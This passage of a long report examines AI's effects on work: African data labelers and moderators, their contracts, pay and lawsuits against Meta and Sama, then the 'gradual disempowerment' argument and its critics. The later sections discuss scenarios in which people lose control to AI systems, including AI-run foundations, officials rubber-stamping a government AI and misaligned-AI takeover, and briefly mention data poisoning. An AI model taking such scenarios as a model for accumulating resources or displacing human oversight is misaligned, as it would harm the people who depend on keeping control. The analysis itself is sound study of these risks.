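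The data differ between jobs where AI replaces people's work and jobs where it assists them. This is more specific support for the economists, whose models distinguish these effects. New tasks in Denmark also support them. About 8 percent of chatbot users there had taken on new tasks because of AI without encouragement from their employer, and about 17 percent had where employers promoted it. The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation also grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, though people who make such moves may be unusually ambitious. Evidence that young people shut out of exposed jobs were still earning less ten years later would count against the more optimistic economists.

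The ethicists' account is mostly about how employers treat people, so job counts can hardly test it. Evidence of closer monitoring or less secure contracts in exposed jobs would support it, even if employment stayed the same. The fall in permanent hires in France would be such evidence if firms had given young people temporary contracts instead. The Danish survey is evidence against the account, at least for office workers, because chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported greater benefits, including more job satisfaction.

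The steady employment of experienced workers isn't evidence against alignment researchers' account, because they don't predict that most people would have lost leverage by 2026. Their account would gain support if pay stagnated and strikes became less effective across many occupations at once while output kept growing. The slower raises for people who stayed in exposed jobs fit that pattern, but an ordinary hiring slump could also explain them. That explanation would be much less plausible if hiring recovered and raises in exposed jobs stayed low.

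## Data workers, who are needed but have little leverage

The payroll and survey studies leave out most of the workers whom AI ethicists write about. Data workers are paid to label, write, rate or moderate the material that companies use to train and run AI systems. Some draw boxes around pedestrians so that a driving system can learn to recognize them, and others pick the better of two chatbot replies. Content moderators decide whether violent videos stay on Facebook. Companies also use moderators' decisions to train software that detects such videos, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*.

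AI companies depend heavily on data workers. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that processing data takes up to 80 percent of the time spent on an AI project. But many data workers have little leverage because each is easy to replace.

### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies employ few data workers directly. As SOMO's *Kenya* describes, they send the work through outsourcing firms or crowdwork platforms. An outsourcing firm hires people to work under managers, usually in an office. A platform posts small tasks online and largely uses software to determine who may do them.

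The client decides what the work is and how long it lasts. The contractor sets wages, but has to pay them out of the client's fee. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI's contracts paid their employer, the San Francisco outsourcing firm Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said the fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* mentions three Sama employees who complained about the gap between the fee and their wages.

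Either Sama or its client could end a contract. Sama canceled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project that involved illegal images. Most of the roughly three dozen labelers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. In April 2026 Meta ended its contract with Sama. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work and failed.

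### The claim that power comes first

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe people in the United States and India who do small online tasks that customers assume a computer has done. They argue that automation keeps creating such tasks, because each advance lets companies attempt something new that software can't quite finish alone. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Adrienne Williams (a former Amazon delivery driver), Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru, puts these workers at the center of AI ethics and argues that anyone who wants ethical AI should support workers who organize across borders.

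Besides their moral claim, these writers make a causal one, that some people have to accept bad terms because jobs are scarce where they live and the law protects them poorly. Companies can therefore buy enormous amounts of human judgment cheaply, which makes it profitable to build systems that need that much. The workers are harmed while these systems are being built, whether or not the systems ever replace anyone.

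There is some historical support for this order of events, since unpaid online work and outsourcing to low-wage countries both predate the AI systems that now depend on them. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers ran chatrooms for AOL, an internet provider. They eventually sued, and Pidoux and colleagues report that the case ended in a $15 million settlement in 2011. Firms also moved call centers to low-wage countries long before they moved data labeling there.

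There is also some evidence that unequal power affects the moderation itself. Moderators in Africa mostly serve English-speaking markets and follow guidelines written for those markets, according to Pidoux and colleagues, while platforms spend little on moderating African languages. If African users and moderators had more say, Facebook would presumably have assigned more of its moderators to posts in Amharic or Hausa.

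But technology also creates some of the inequality. A labeler in Nairobi competes with one in Manila only because software can split a job into small pieces and send them anywhere. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that giving workers more power would improve their terms even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

Fairwork, a research project, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Sama at first met none of its thresholds. After talks with Fairwork's researchers, it made 24 policy changes and scored 5 in 2023. These changes required no new technology, so at least some of the bad conditions had been a choice. In the 2024/2025 follow-up, however, the score fell to 3.

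### How companies can need the work but not the worker

Crowdwork platforms usually pay by the piece. A task that pays 20 cents and takes two minutes seems to pay $6 an hour, but a worker who spends another four minutes finding it earns $2 an hour. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) covers 2,676 workers who did 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than $7.25, the American federal minimum wage. Because a platform pays nothing to waiting workers, it can sign up far more of them than it needs, so someone is always ready to replace a worker who objects to the rate.

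Outsourcing firms mostly pay salaries, but they use short contracts to similar effect. Tighanimine and colleagues obtained some of these contracts using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them. The law can apply outside Europe if the organization has European operations. Five former moderators, who were also partners in the research, sent requests between November 2024 and March 2025. Three wrote to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing firm formerly known in Kenya as Majorel, and two to Sama.

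Both firms first replied that Kenyan law applied, then sent part of what the workers had asked for. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or a letter of appointment.

The documents show how easily the firms could let people go. One Sama worker had two one-year renewals, then one for a week, then one for three months. A Teleperformance contract had a six-month probation period during which the worker could quit or be dismissed with only 15 days' notice. Managers could change workers' tasks and hours. Workers also had to train newcomers, which they took as a sign that the firm could easily replace them.

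Secrecy agreements make it harder for workers to share information with each other. The two that Sama disclosed covered information about employees and the company's operations, which could include hours and performance standards. They lasted for five years after the worker left and let the company seek a court order against anyone who talked. Neither worker had received a copy when she was hired.

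Workers often don't know exactly what they are working on, or for whom. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer representative" and said the job would be translation. Sama's description of another moderator's duties never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned disturbing material. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who labeled pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job writing the messages of supposed AI companions. He could only guess that the lonely people who wrote to him were in the United States. Workers who can't identify the client can't use bad publicity to put pressure on it, and an outsourcing firm that few consumers have heard of has less to lose from such publicity.

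People who work through platforms can also lose their income overnight. *Ghost Work* describes how Amazon closed the Mechanical Turk account of an Indian worker called Riyaz, who lost the money in it and got no useful explanation. A whole country can lose access just as suddenly. Tighanimine and colleagues cite Scale AI, an American data company that stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

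The accounts of five former workers, all active in a union, can't show how common these terms are. But the contracts came from the firms, so they are good evidence of what the firms wrote. In a broader study, Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 companies that together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, and surveyed 81 data workers, almost all of them moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 63 who described their contracts, 15 had contracts shorter than three months and 7 had no contract. Fourteen of those 15 had worked for Sama, so very short contracts may be more typical of Sama than of the industry. When asked about problems at work, 52 of 63 respondents mentioned fear of reprisal for speaking up.

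The union distributed the questionnaire, and 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed. The survey may therefore exaggerate how unhappy the workforce is. But workers who fear reprisal might avoid a union's questionnaire while still employed.

Sama's contracts required close knowledge of the political and social situation in the relevant market, which seems at odds with the idea that anyone could do the work. A moderator who can recognize a coded threat in Amharic should be harder to replace than someone who draws boxes around cars. That skill ought to raise her pay, but she would have to know how much the client needed it and be free to discuss it with her colleagues.

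### Is a bad job better than none?

The salaries in these contracts are low by the standards of the companies that benefit from them. At 130 shillings to the dollar and 45 hours a week, the two Teleperformance salaries come to about $1.20 and $1.40 an hour, and the Sama salaries to about $2.40 with an allowance. In the survey, 47 of the 56 people who gave a figure earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. High earners pull up an average, and most workers in any country tend to earn less than it, so this comparison doesn't show that the respondents earn less than most Kenyan workers. Many Kenyans also work informally, often for less than a moderator earns.

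Defenders of the industry can reasonably argue that people take these jobs because their other options are worse. They can also cite *Evaluating Sama's training and job programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), a randomized trial by Atkin, Schoar and Wahinya. In it, applicants who got both training and a job referral from Sama later earned more than those who got neither. If higher costs drove Sama out of Kenya, some of its workers would be worse off.

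The ethicists can accept this and still ask how the two sides divide the gains. Suppose a labeler could earn $1.50 an hour elsewhere and gets $2, while her employer could pay her up to $6 without losing money. She gains 50 cents an hour and the employer gains $4. Closing the project would hurt her, but she gets only a ninth of the total gain because so many others would do the job for $2.

A second reply, which applies mainly to moderation, is that accepting a job is good evidence that someone prefers it only if they know what it involves. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who joined Sama and, a few weeks into the job, came across the faces of his friends. The Teleperformance worker who expected to translate text had not agreed to look at traumatic material either. Asia told Koebler that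 the work left him with insomnia and damaged his marriage, and wages alone can't show whether someone is better off after such harm.

The objection is strongest when a single country tries to raise standards, since the work can move to another country. It is much weaker against giving workers copies of their contracts or an honest description of the job, which would cost almost nothing.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

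Data workers have turned mainly to Kenyan courts to test whether a client is legally responsible for how its contractor treats them. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, lost his job in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to organize, according to MediaWell. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, alleging forced labor, human trafficking and union busting. A month later, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, Conflict of Laws reports.

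In January 2023 Sama gave up content moderation, and more than 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. Meta moved the work to Majorel. Forty-three moderators sued in March, and the number later grew to 185. They alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If that is true, the moderators couldn't turn to the obvious alternative employer, which needed people with exactly their experience.

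Meta argued that it wasn't based in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case, and the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeal in September 2024. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. The court had ordered the companies to keep paying the moderators in the meantime, but a speaker in a discussion published by Tech Policy Press said Sama and Meta ignored the order.

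The government then took the industry's side. Two months after the appeal ruling, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot defended a bill to protect outsourcing firms' clients from workers' lawsuits. He said it would make Kenya more attractive to investors, Kenyans.co.ke reports. President William Ruto told the industry that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of the trouble it was having in Kenya, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*.

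Ruto spoke too soon, because the bill was still going through parliament. Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, reports that tech workers challenged it in the High Court and blamed it on lobbying by technology companies. Kipruto (2026), in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, reports that gig workers' leaders were still asking for changes in July 2026. In August, parliament approved amendments that make contractors such as Sama liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, conclude that this disadvantages Sama but in effect frees Meta and other clients from liability.

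A worker can still sue under such a rule, but only the contractor, which has less money and less control over the work than the client. If she wins, the contractor may raise its price, and the client can then look for a cheaper contractor in another country. A rule that made the client jointly liable would be harder to escape this way, because the client would still be liable for the next contractor it used in Kenya.

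Other Kenyan rulings have helped workers more. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report a ruling that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers* (Kamau, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court barred employers from using repeated short contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff. That case concerned a county government, but its reasoning could help workers whose contracts Sama kept renewing.

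In one of the newer claims, 30 former Meta moderators are suing for about 28 million dollars, or more than 900,000 dollars each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, called for compensation, investigations and tighter outsourcing rules, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

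Moderation in Nairobi has given people who never worked there a way to sue. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Gunmen killed one petitioner's father after Facebook posts had named him. Meta said the case belonged in an American court. Kenya's High Court disagreed because moderators were reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the petitioners filed in December 2022, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. Sama stopped that work three months later. The court was due to consider new evidence on November 12, 2026. Hosting the work therefore gives a country some legal power over the company, but Gathimba thinks Kenya's government has sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

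### Organizing without being able to strike

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT formed the African Content Moderators Union. *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge's documentary about the union, was made for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces. Annotators in Kenya have the Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general is Asia. It seeks better pay, mental health care and an end to the harshest secrecy agreements, and it recruited members at a large event in a Nairobi park in February 2026.

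The leaders of these groups have often lost the jobs they want to improve. All five members of the moderators' steering committee have left their employers, and they say the firms were retaliating against them. A former moderator can sue, testify and speak to reporters, but she can no longer withhold her work. Like the oil workers' union after its failed strike in 1962, the moderators have looked for other sources of leverage, mostly in courts and parliament. The data requests are part of this effort, because a worker who has her contract can prove what the company promised her.

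Moderators who are still employed might have more leverage than they have been able to use. Posts have to be reviewed within hours, so users would soon notice a strike by everyone who moderates a particular language. Labelers have a weaker position, since a client can often stockpile labels or delay a training run by a week. To organize a strike, either group would need to reach workers in several countries and companies, who may have signed agreements not to discuss their work.

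### Withholding data instead of labor

Users and creators also supply AI companies with material, usually without pay. In *Data Leverage* (2021), Nicholas Vincent and colleagues argue that these people could gain power by withholding it. They could hold "data strikes", in which they delete data or stop producing it, engage in "data poisoning" by supplying misleading data, or give their data to a competitor. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen had found through simulation that a strike by enough users could noticeably worsen a recommendation system.

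Website owners have tried something similar. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the files that website owners use to tell automated programs what they may copy. Within about a year, owners had closed off more than 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in a widely used collection of web text. But these sources made up a small part of the collection, and only about 5 percent of all its text became restricted. Companies can also ignore these files, and they may already have copies of the text from before the restrictions.

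A single novelist has about as little leverage as a single annotator, because an AI company needs a lot of writing but doesn't need hers. A large news publisher has a better chance of getting paid, since it controls a lot of text and every day produces more that the company can't already have. Novelists would have to act together to get similar terms. Otherwise they could undercut one another, which is also the risk that collective ownership of work data can protect employees from.

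### Expert annotators and labels made by AI

As AI systems have improved, companies have hired more doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions and check the answers. Mercor, an American company that recruits these experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than 85 dollars an hour on average. Such experts often work for the same kind of intermediary as other data workers, and on similarly short projects. But a doctor can earn well by seeing patients, so she won't label data for 2 dollars an hour, and fewer people can replace her.

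The high pay of some annotators fits the ethicists' claim that prior inequality determines the terms, since these annotators had good alternatives before they started. It conflicts with any version of the claim in which AI companies treat all data workers badly. The well-paid annotators have leverage because they could return to their professions, so if AI made doctors cheaper to replace, doctors who work as annotators would lose leverage there too.

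Expertise doesn't give much security either. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products, many with advanced degrees, had lost their jobs. Those hired directly by the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through another contractor earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Some had been organizing over pay and conditions. According to internal documents that Wired saw, GlobalLogic was also using the raters' work to train a system that could do the rating.

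AI can already make many labels itself. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label. A person paid 2 dollars an hour would have to label more than 11 texts a minute to match that price. AI companies also use models to judge other models' answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model follows a list of written principles to judge which answers are less harmful.

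Replacing a worker who makes simple labels probably now costs less than a wage anyone could live on. Stronger unions can't raise pay above that cost, so the remedies that ethicists favor will help these workers less than they help moderators who know a rare language. Gray and Suri would expect new human tasks to appear, and so far such tasks have appeared, but they may go to a doctor in California instead of a former labeler in Nairobi.

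If AI takes over moderation too, far fewer people will have to watch videos of murders for a living. The moderators will also lose their chance to strike, and Meta would have even less reason to settle with those the work has already harmed.

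## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud think nearly everyone could end up like a moderator replaced by software, with no work to withhold. They think people would then lose influence as voters and consumers too. They call this gradual disempowerment and set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version, *Position* (2025), that July.

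People could lose influence by handing over one task or decision after another, because each handover saves time or money, until at some point they can't take them back. This could happen without any AI seizing power, and even if AI systems do roughly what their operators ask.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
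2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
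5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims, which the paper's example of a coffee drinker helps to explain. When she orders a flat white instead of an espresso, she influences the economy explicitly. She also benefits from businesses' need for workers, which she never chose. The café, the shipping company and the farm all have to pay people to work, and those people spend their wages on things that people want.

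Suppose machines grow, ship and brew the coffee. The drinker can still order what she likes if she has money, but no company in the supply chain has to pay a person anymore. The companies' best customers may be other companies, which want electricity and chips. If her money came from a job that a machine now does, she has also lost her explicit influence, because the café has no reason to cater to someone who can't pay.

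Kulveit and colleagues point out that people find it hard to see how much implicit alignment matters because they have never lived without it. This also makes the second claim hard to test. No modern economy has run without human workers, so the evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that depend on oil revenue.

### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to adopt AI, which would apply even if nobody wanted an economy without human workers:

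- Competition punishes firms that hold back. A freight company that keeps its human dispatchers will lose customers to rivals with cheaper software.
- AI is easier to scale. A company can copy a trained AI in minutes, but it takes years to train another engineer.
- Regulators write rules more slowly than companies adopt new systems.
- People who expect AI to take over stop investing in human skills.

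The fourth pressure, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, can be self-fulfilling. If a firm stops training junior staff because it expects AI to do their work, it will have few experienced staff in ten years and may then need the AI. The fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI fits this pattern, though payroll data can't show what employers expected.

All four pressures depend on AI being able to do the work. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* points out that the paper's only chart follows one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which human tasks run out and labor's share collapses. In another, the tasks never run out and people keep their share, at least at first. So the third claim assumes an answer to a question economists are still debating.

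*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the related assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a popular revolt against automation could interrupt that progress. But a ten-year pause would only delay the problem unless people used the time to change who owns AI or how governments control it.

### Richer but less powerful

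The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may get richer but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In the absolute kind, they can no longer reliably get what they need.

People could suffer the first kind for a long time without the second. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires grew about 70,000-fold, 1 percent of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That growth amounts to about 16 doublings, which would take a few years if the economy doubled every few months. A few generous billionaires could then end poverty, but everyone else would depend on their generosity.

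In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described how the relative kind might turn into the absolute kind. At first, most goods and services get cheaper, and people enjoy "luxury apartments" while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes once that economy has doubled many times and land or energy is scarce again. A family living on one acre is then using sunlight and space that could run many AI systems, and others in the economy may come to see that as selfish. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small income from the machine economy forever, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable.

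Neither kind is necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain it, and adds that dependence on AI need not lead to that outcome. A city, for example, depends completely on its waterworks but can still dismiss the manager. The sixth claim therefore requires a reason why people couldn't reverse course after noticing the harm, in addition to evidence that they rely on AI.

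### Moving the burden to the state

Part of the argument is that the economy, the state and culture would all weaken people's position at once. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for rules that suit them. A government that gets its revenue from those companies has reasons to agree. If AI also writes most of what people read and watch, it may influence what they want from companies and the government.

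Kulveit noticed that people who hear this argument tend to move the problem from one system to another. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, he describes people telling him that the state will share out the money if workers lose their wages. When he asks why the state would do that, they point to democratic values, and when he asks what will preserve those values, they may point back to the economy. Each reply is reasonable by itself, since states do redistribute and voters do care about fairness. But all of these systems would depend less on people, so each would become a weaker backup for the others just when it is needed.

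Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year from a hospital and pays $15,000 of it in tax. An AI takes her job, and the government taxes the hospital's AI to pay her the same $60,000. Her income is at least as high as before. But the hospital used to lose a nurse if it stopped paying her, and the government used to lose $15,000 a year in tax if she became too ill to work. Now the hospital would gain if the tax on its AI ended, and the government would save $60,000 a year if it stopped paying her. Her employer's self-interest used to help protect her income, and now only politics does.

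She also can no longer fall back on work if her other income stops. One of Kulveit's coauthors argues in a comment on a forum post that a worker who loses her savings can keep working, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

This doesn't show that the state would fail her. Pensioners already depend on such payments, and rich democracies mostly keep paying them. Kulveit and colleagues still need to argue separately that governments would stop serving people they don't need. The point about shifted burdens only shows how much depends on that argument.

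In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. A later government could still change the law to take away their property, but that is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

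Timing may matter as much as design. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of sharing the gains but deliberately set aside how the state would raise the money. That is a sensible limit for an article, but it leaves out the part that worries Kulveit most.

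Duvenaud adds that state payments could set people against each other. When most people work, one person can earn more without anyone else earning less. But if everyone lives on a fixed fund, each group gains by arguing that another deserves less, and Duvenaud compares them to baby birds cheeping for the same food. He concedes that they could also unite to demand a larger fund.

### If people own the machines

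Davidson mainly objects that the argument overlooks capital. If AI systems do all the work but own nothing, all income goes to the people who own the AI, the land and the companies. People as a group would control as much of the money as before. Most of them might have little of it, but the problem would then be power concentration, since some people would still be very powerful.

Imagine a country of 100 people with a total income of $10 million a year, 60 percent of it from wages. Everyone earns the same wage. Ten people own 80 percent of the capital, and the other 90 own equal parts of the rest. Then AI takes over all the work and wages fall to zero.

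| | Income of each large owner | Income of each other person |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $380,000 | about $69,000 |
| After, if total income stays the same | $800,000 | about $22,000 |
| After, if total income grows tenfold | $8 million | about $222,000 |

Without growth, the 90 lose about two-thirds of their income, and total income would have to triple for them to recover it. If total income grows tenfold, their own income more than triples. Either way, their share of the country's income falls from 62 to 20 percent, and they can no longer strike because nobody needs their work. The ten large owners also lose their wages and their leverage as workers, but they gain far more as owners.

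Splitting the rest of the capital equally makes the result look better than it would be. If half of the 90 own nothing, those 45 people's income falls from $60,000 a year to zero, and growth won't help them unless someone gives them money.

But people receive every dollar in the table, so humanity as a whole has lost nothing to machines. That could remain true indefinitely. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return and keeps the share of the world's wealth they had when AI took over.

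Kulveit replied to Davidson that ordinary investors may not be able to keep up with an economy changing so fast. He cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which expresses doubt that people could live off their capital by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the start. If the whole economy grew by 20 percent a year, but the companies that ordinary people can invest in grew by only 15 percent, people who started out owning everything would be 66 times as rich after 30 years but own only 28 percent of the economy. One of the coauthors adds that the law already keeps most Americans and Canadians out of some of the best investments, such as shares in private AI companies.

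It is unclear from that reply who owns the other 72 percent. If it belongs to the founders of AI companies and their friends, Davidson is right that the result is power concentration. Another commenter made a similar point, noting that legal limits on investing are at least as strict for AI systems as for people. Humanity as a whole loses out only if some of the wealth ends up with no human owner who can use it.

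Kulveit has described how people might lose influence without any AI disobeying. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and lets AI systems run it, because human trustees would be less reliable. The foundation keeps its patents, reinvests its income, and keeps its original purpose even if the founder later changes their mind. The AI systems are doing exactly what the founder asked, but no person receives the money or decides how to spend it. Ordinary foundations already outlive their founders, so the scenario is plausible on a small scale. It would take a great many such foundations, or very fast-growing ones, to leave people with only a small part of the economy.

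Duvenaud prefers a comparison with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* objects that aristocrats were never a single class with shared interests. A simpler problem with the comparison is that the aristocrats lost ground to other people, industrialists who could own factories, whereas an AI can't own anything under present law.

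### Whether it takes a misaligned AI

Davidson also thinks that the stronger versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI, because the leaders of the main AI companies and of the United States and China would want to stay in power. If their AI systems gave them accurate information, they would foresee the danger, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

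Kulveit answers that whether aligned AI would prevent the problem depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that serves the real interests of all humanity would prevent it almost by definition. But he thinks the argument still holds for an AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. For example, a government's AI could serve the government as an institution, and officials might then sign whatever it recommends. Or it could serve the president personally, but that would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

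Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice that they were becoming rubber stamps and change the AI's goals. Kulveit points to Britain, where people do many things in the name of a king who has almost no say in them. But as one reader replied, British kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne to a rival, so the history looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual loss of power.

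One of the coauthors offers a better explanation for why leaders might knowingly give up control. Leaders could accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for the next hundred years and lets their AI take over afterwards. A leader who refuses such a deal while rivals accept might lose power long before the hundred years are up. Selfishness or fear of losing would be enough to make leaders accept, even if nobody deceived them. But leaders who expected AI to extend their lives by centuries would have a strong reason to hold out for better terms.

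Davidson also thinks people could wait and deal with these problems as they appear, with much better AI to help them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests one reason this might fail. In its scenario, set around 2049, politicians keep rescuing industries that are visibly collapsing and never address the slow decline in people's economic role. Governments often behave like this, as they have with climate change. But mass unemployment is highly visible, so governments would probably react to the loss of jobs much sooner than to the loss of leverage.

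Together, the objections about ownership and alignment weaken the claim that everyone would lose power. They count much less against the claim that most people would, because the 90 people in the example lose their leverage whether ten people or nobody ends up in charge. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few keep it, without those few having to plan a coup.

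### Whether institutions serve people now

In 2026, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the first claim, that societies are already fairly well aligned with people. The critic argued that schools, media and governments had begun to neglect people's interests long before AI. For instance, the share of American adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. If people already struggle to understand and correct their institutions, they will hand over decisions to AI sooner and be slower to notice what they have lost.

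The critic's best evidence about government comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied 1,779 US policy questions between 1981 and 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagreed with the rich or with organized interests, the citizens generally lost. Average Americans still got many of the policies they wanted, but largely because richer people wanted them too.

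Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that present institutions be better than they would be if they didn't depend on people. A society could treat its workers badly now and still treat them worse once it no longer needed them. Gilens and Page's result may even make the argument more worrying. If votes alone do little, ordinary people must owe much of what they get to interests they share with the powerful, such as having a healthy and educated workforce.

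But the result also counts against the idea that being useful gives people much political influence. Nearly all of those citizens lived in households that depended on work, in an economy that couldn't run without it, and they still lost when they disagreed with the rich. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) and asks when humans were ever in control. If they never were, they have less to lose to AI. The literacy figures don't show how much worse things could get.

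Cowen calls the paper "one of the smarter arguments" he has seen but is very far from convinced. He expects many people to own AI because cheap copies of good models appear quickly, and he sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would work together against humans. He also points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet the rest of society rarely gangs up on her.

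The second of these points misses the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who don't assume that AI systems act together against people. The third is more interesting, but it depends on why people leave her alone. If one employer mistreats her, another can hire her, so competition between employers protects her even if none of them is kind. She loses that protection if no employer wants her, though shops would still compete for whatever money she had.

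### What Kulveit thinks economists leave out

In February 2026 Kulveit published *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. He argues that economists who write about AGI change a few numbers in their models and assume that the rest of society stays the same. He thinks their mathematics is correct, but that their conclusions depend on assumptions so familiar that nobody writes them down.

One of these assumptions is that property is secure. Owning something often means that a company or government has your name in a database and that the state will use force to defend your claim, so assuming secure property also means assuming something about who controls the state. Another assumption is that people do all the consuming. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would count as demand, and the economy could grow quickly while producing little that people want.

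Economists also usually treat people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people dealing with a far more capable AI to a five-year-old whose parents can change much of what she wants by choosing what to show her. The law protects children partly for this reason, and adults might need similar protection. If they did, economists would find it hard to keep assuming that whatever adults choose to buy is good for them.

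Kulveit's most useful example is comparative advantage, the principle that people can always gain by specializing in what they do relatively best, even if someone else is better at everything. This works because the better worker has limited time. A lawyer will hire a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. But if she could copy herself for a few cents, she would have a copy do the typing. In theory the secretary could still find work, but only by charging less than the copy costs, which might be thousands of times below the minimum wage. Restrepo's model puts the same limit on wages, so at least some economists have taken this into account.

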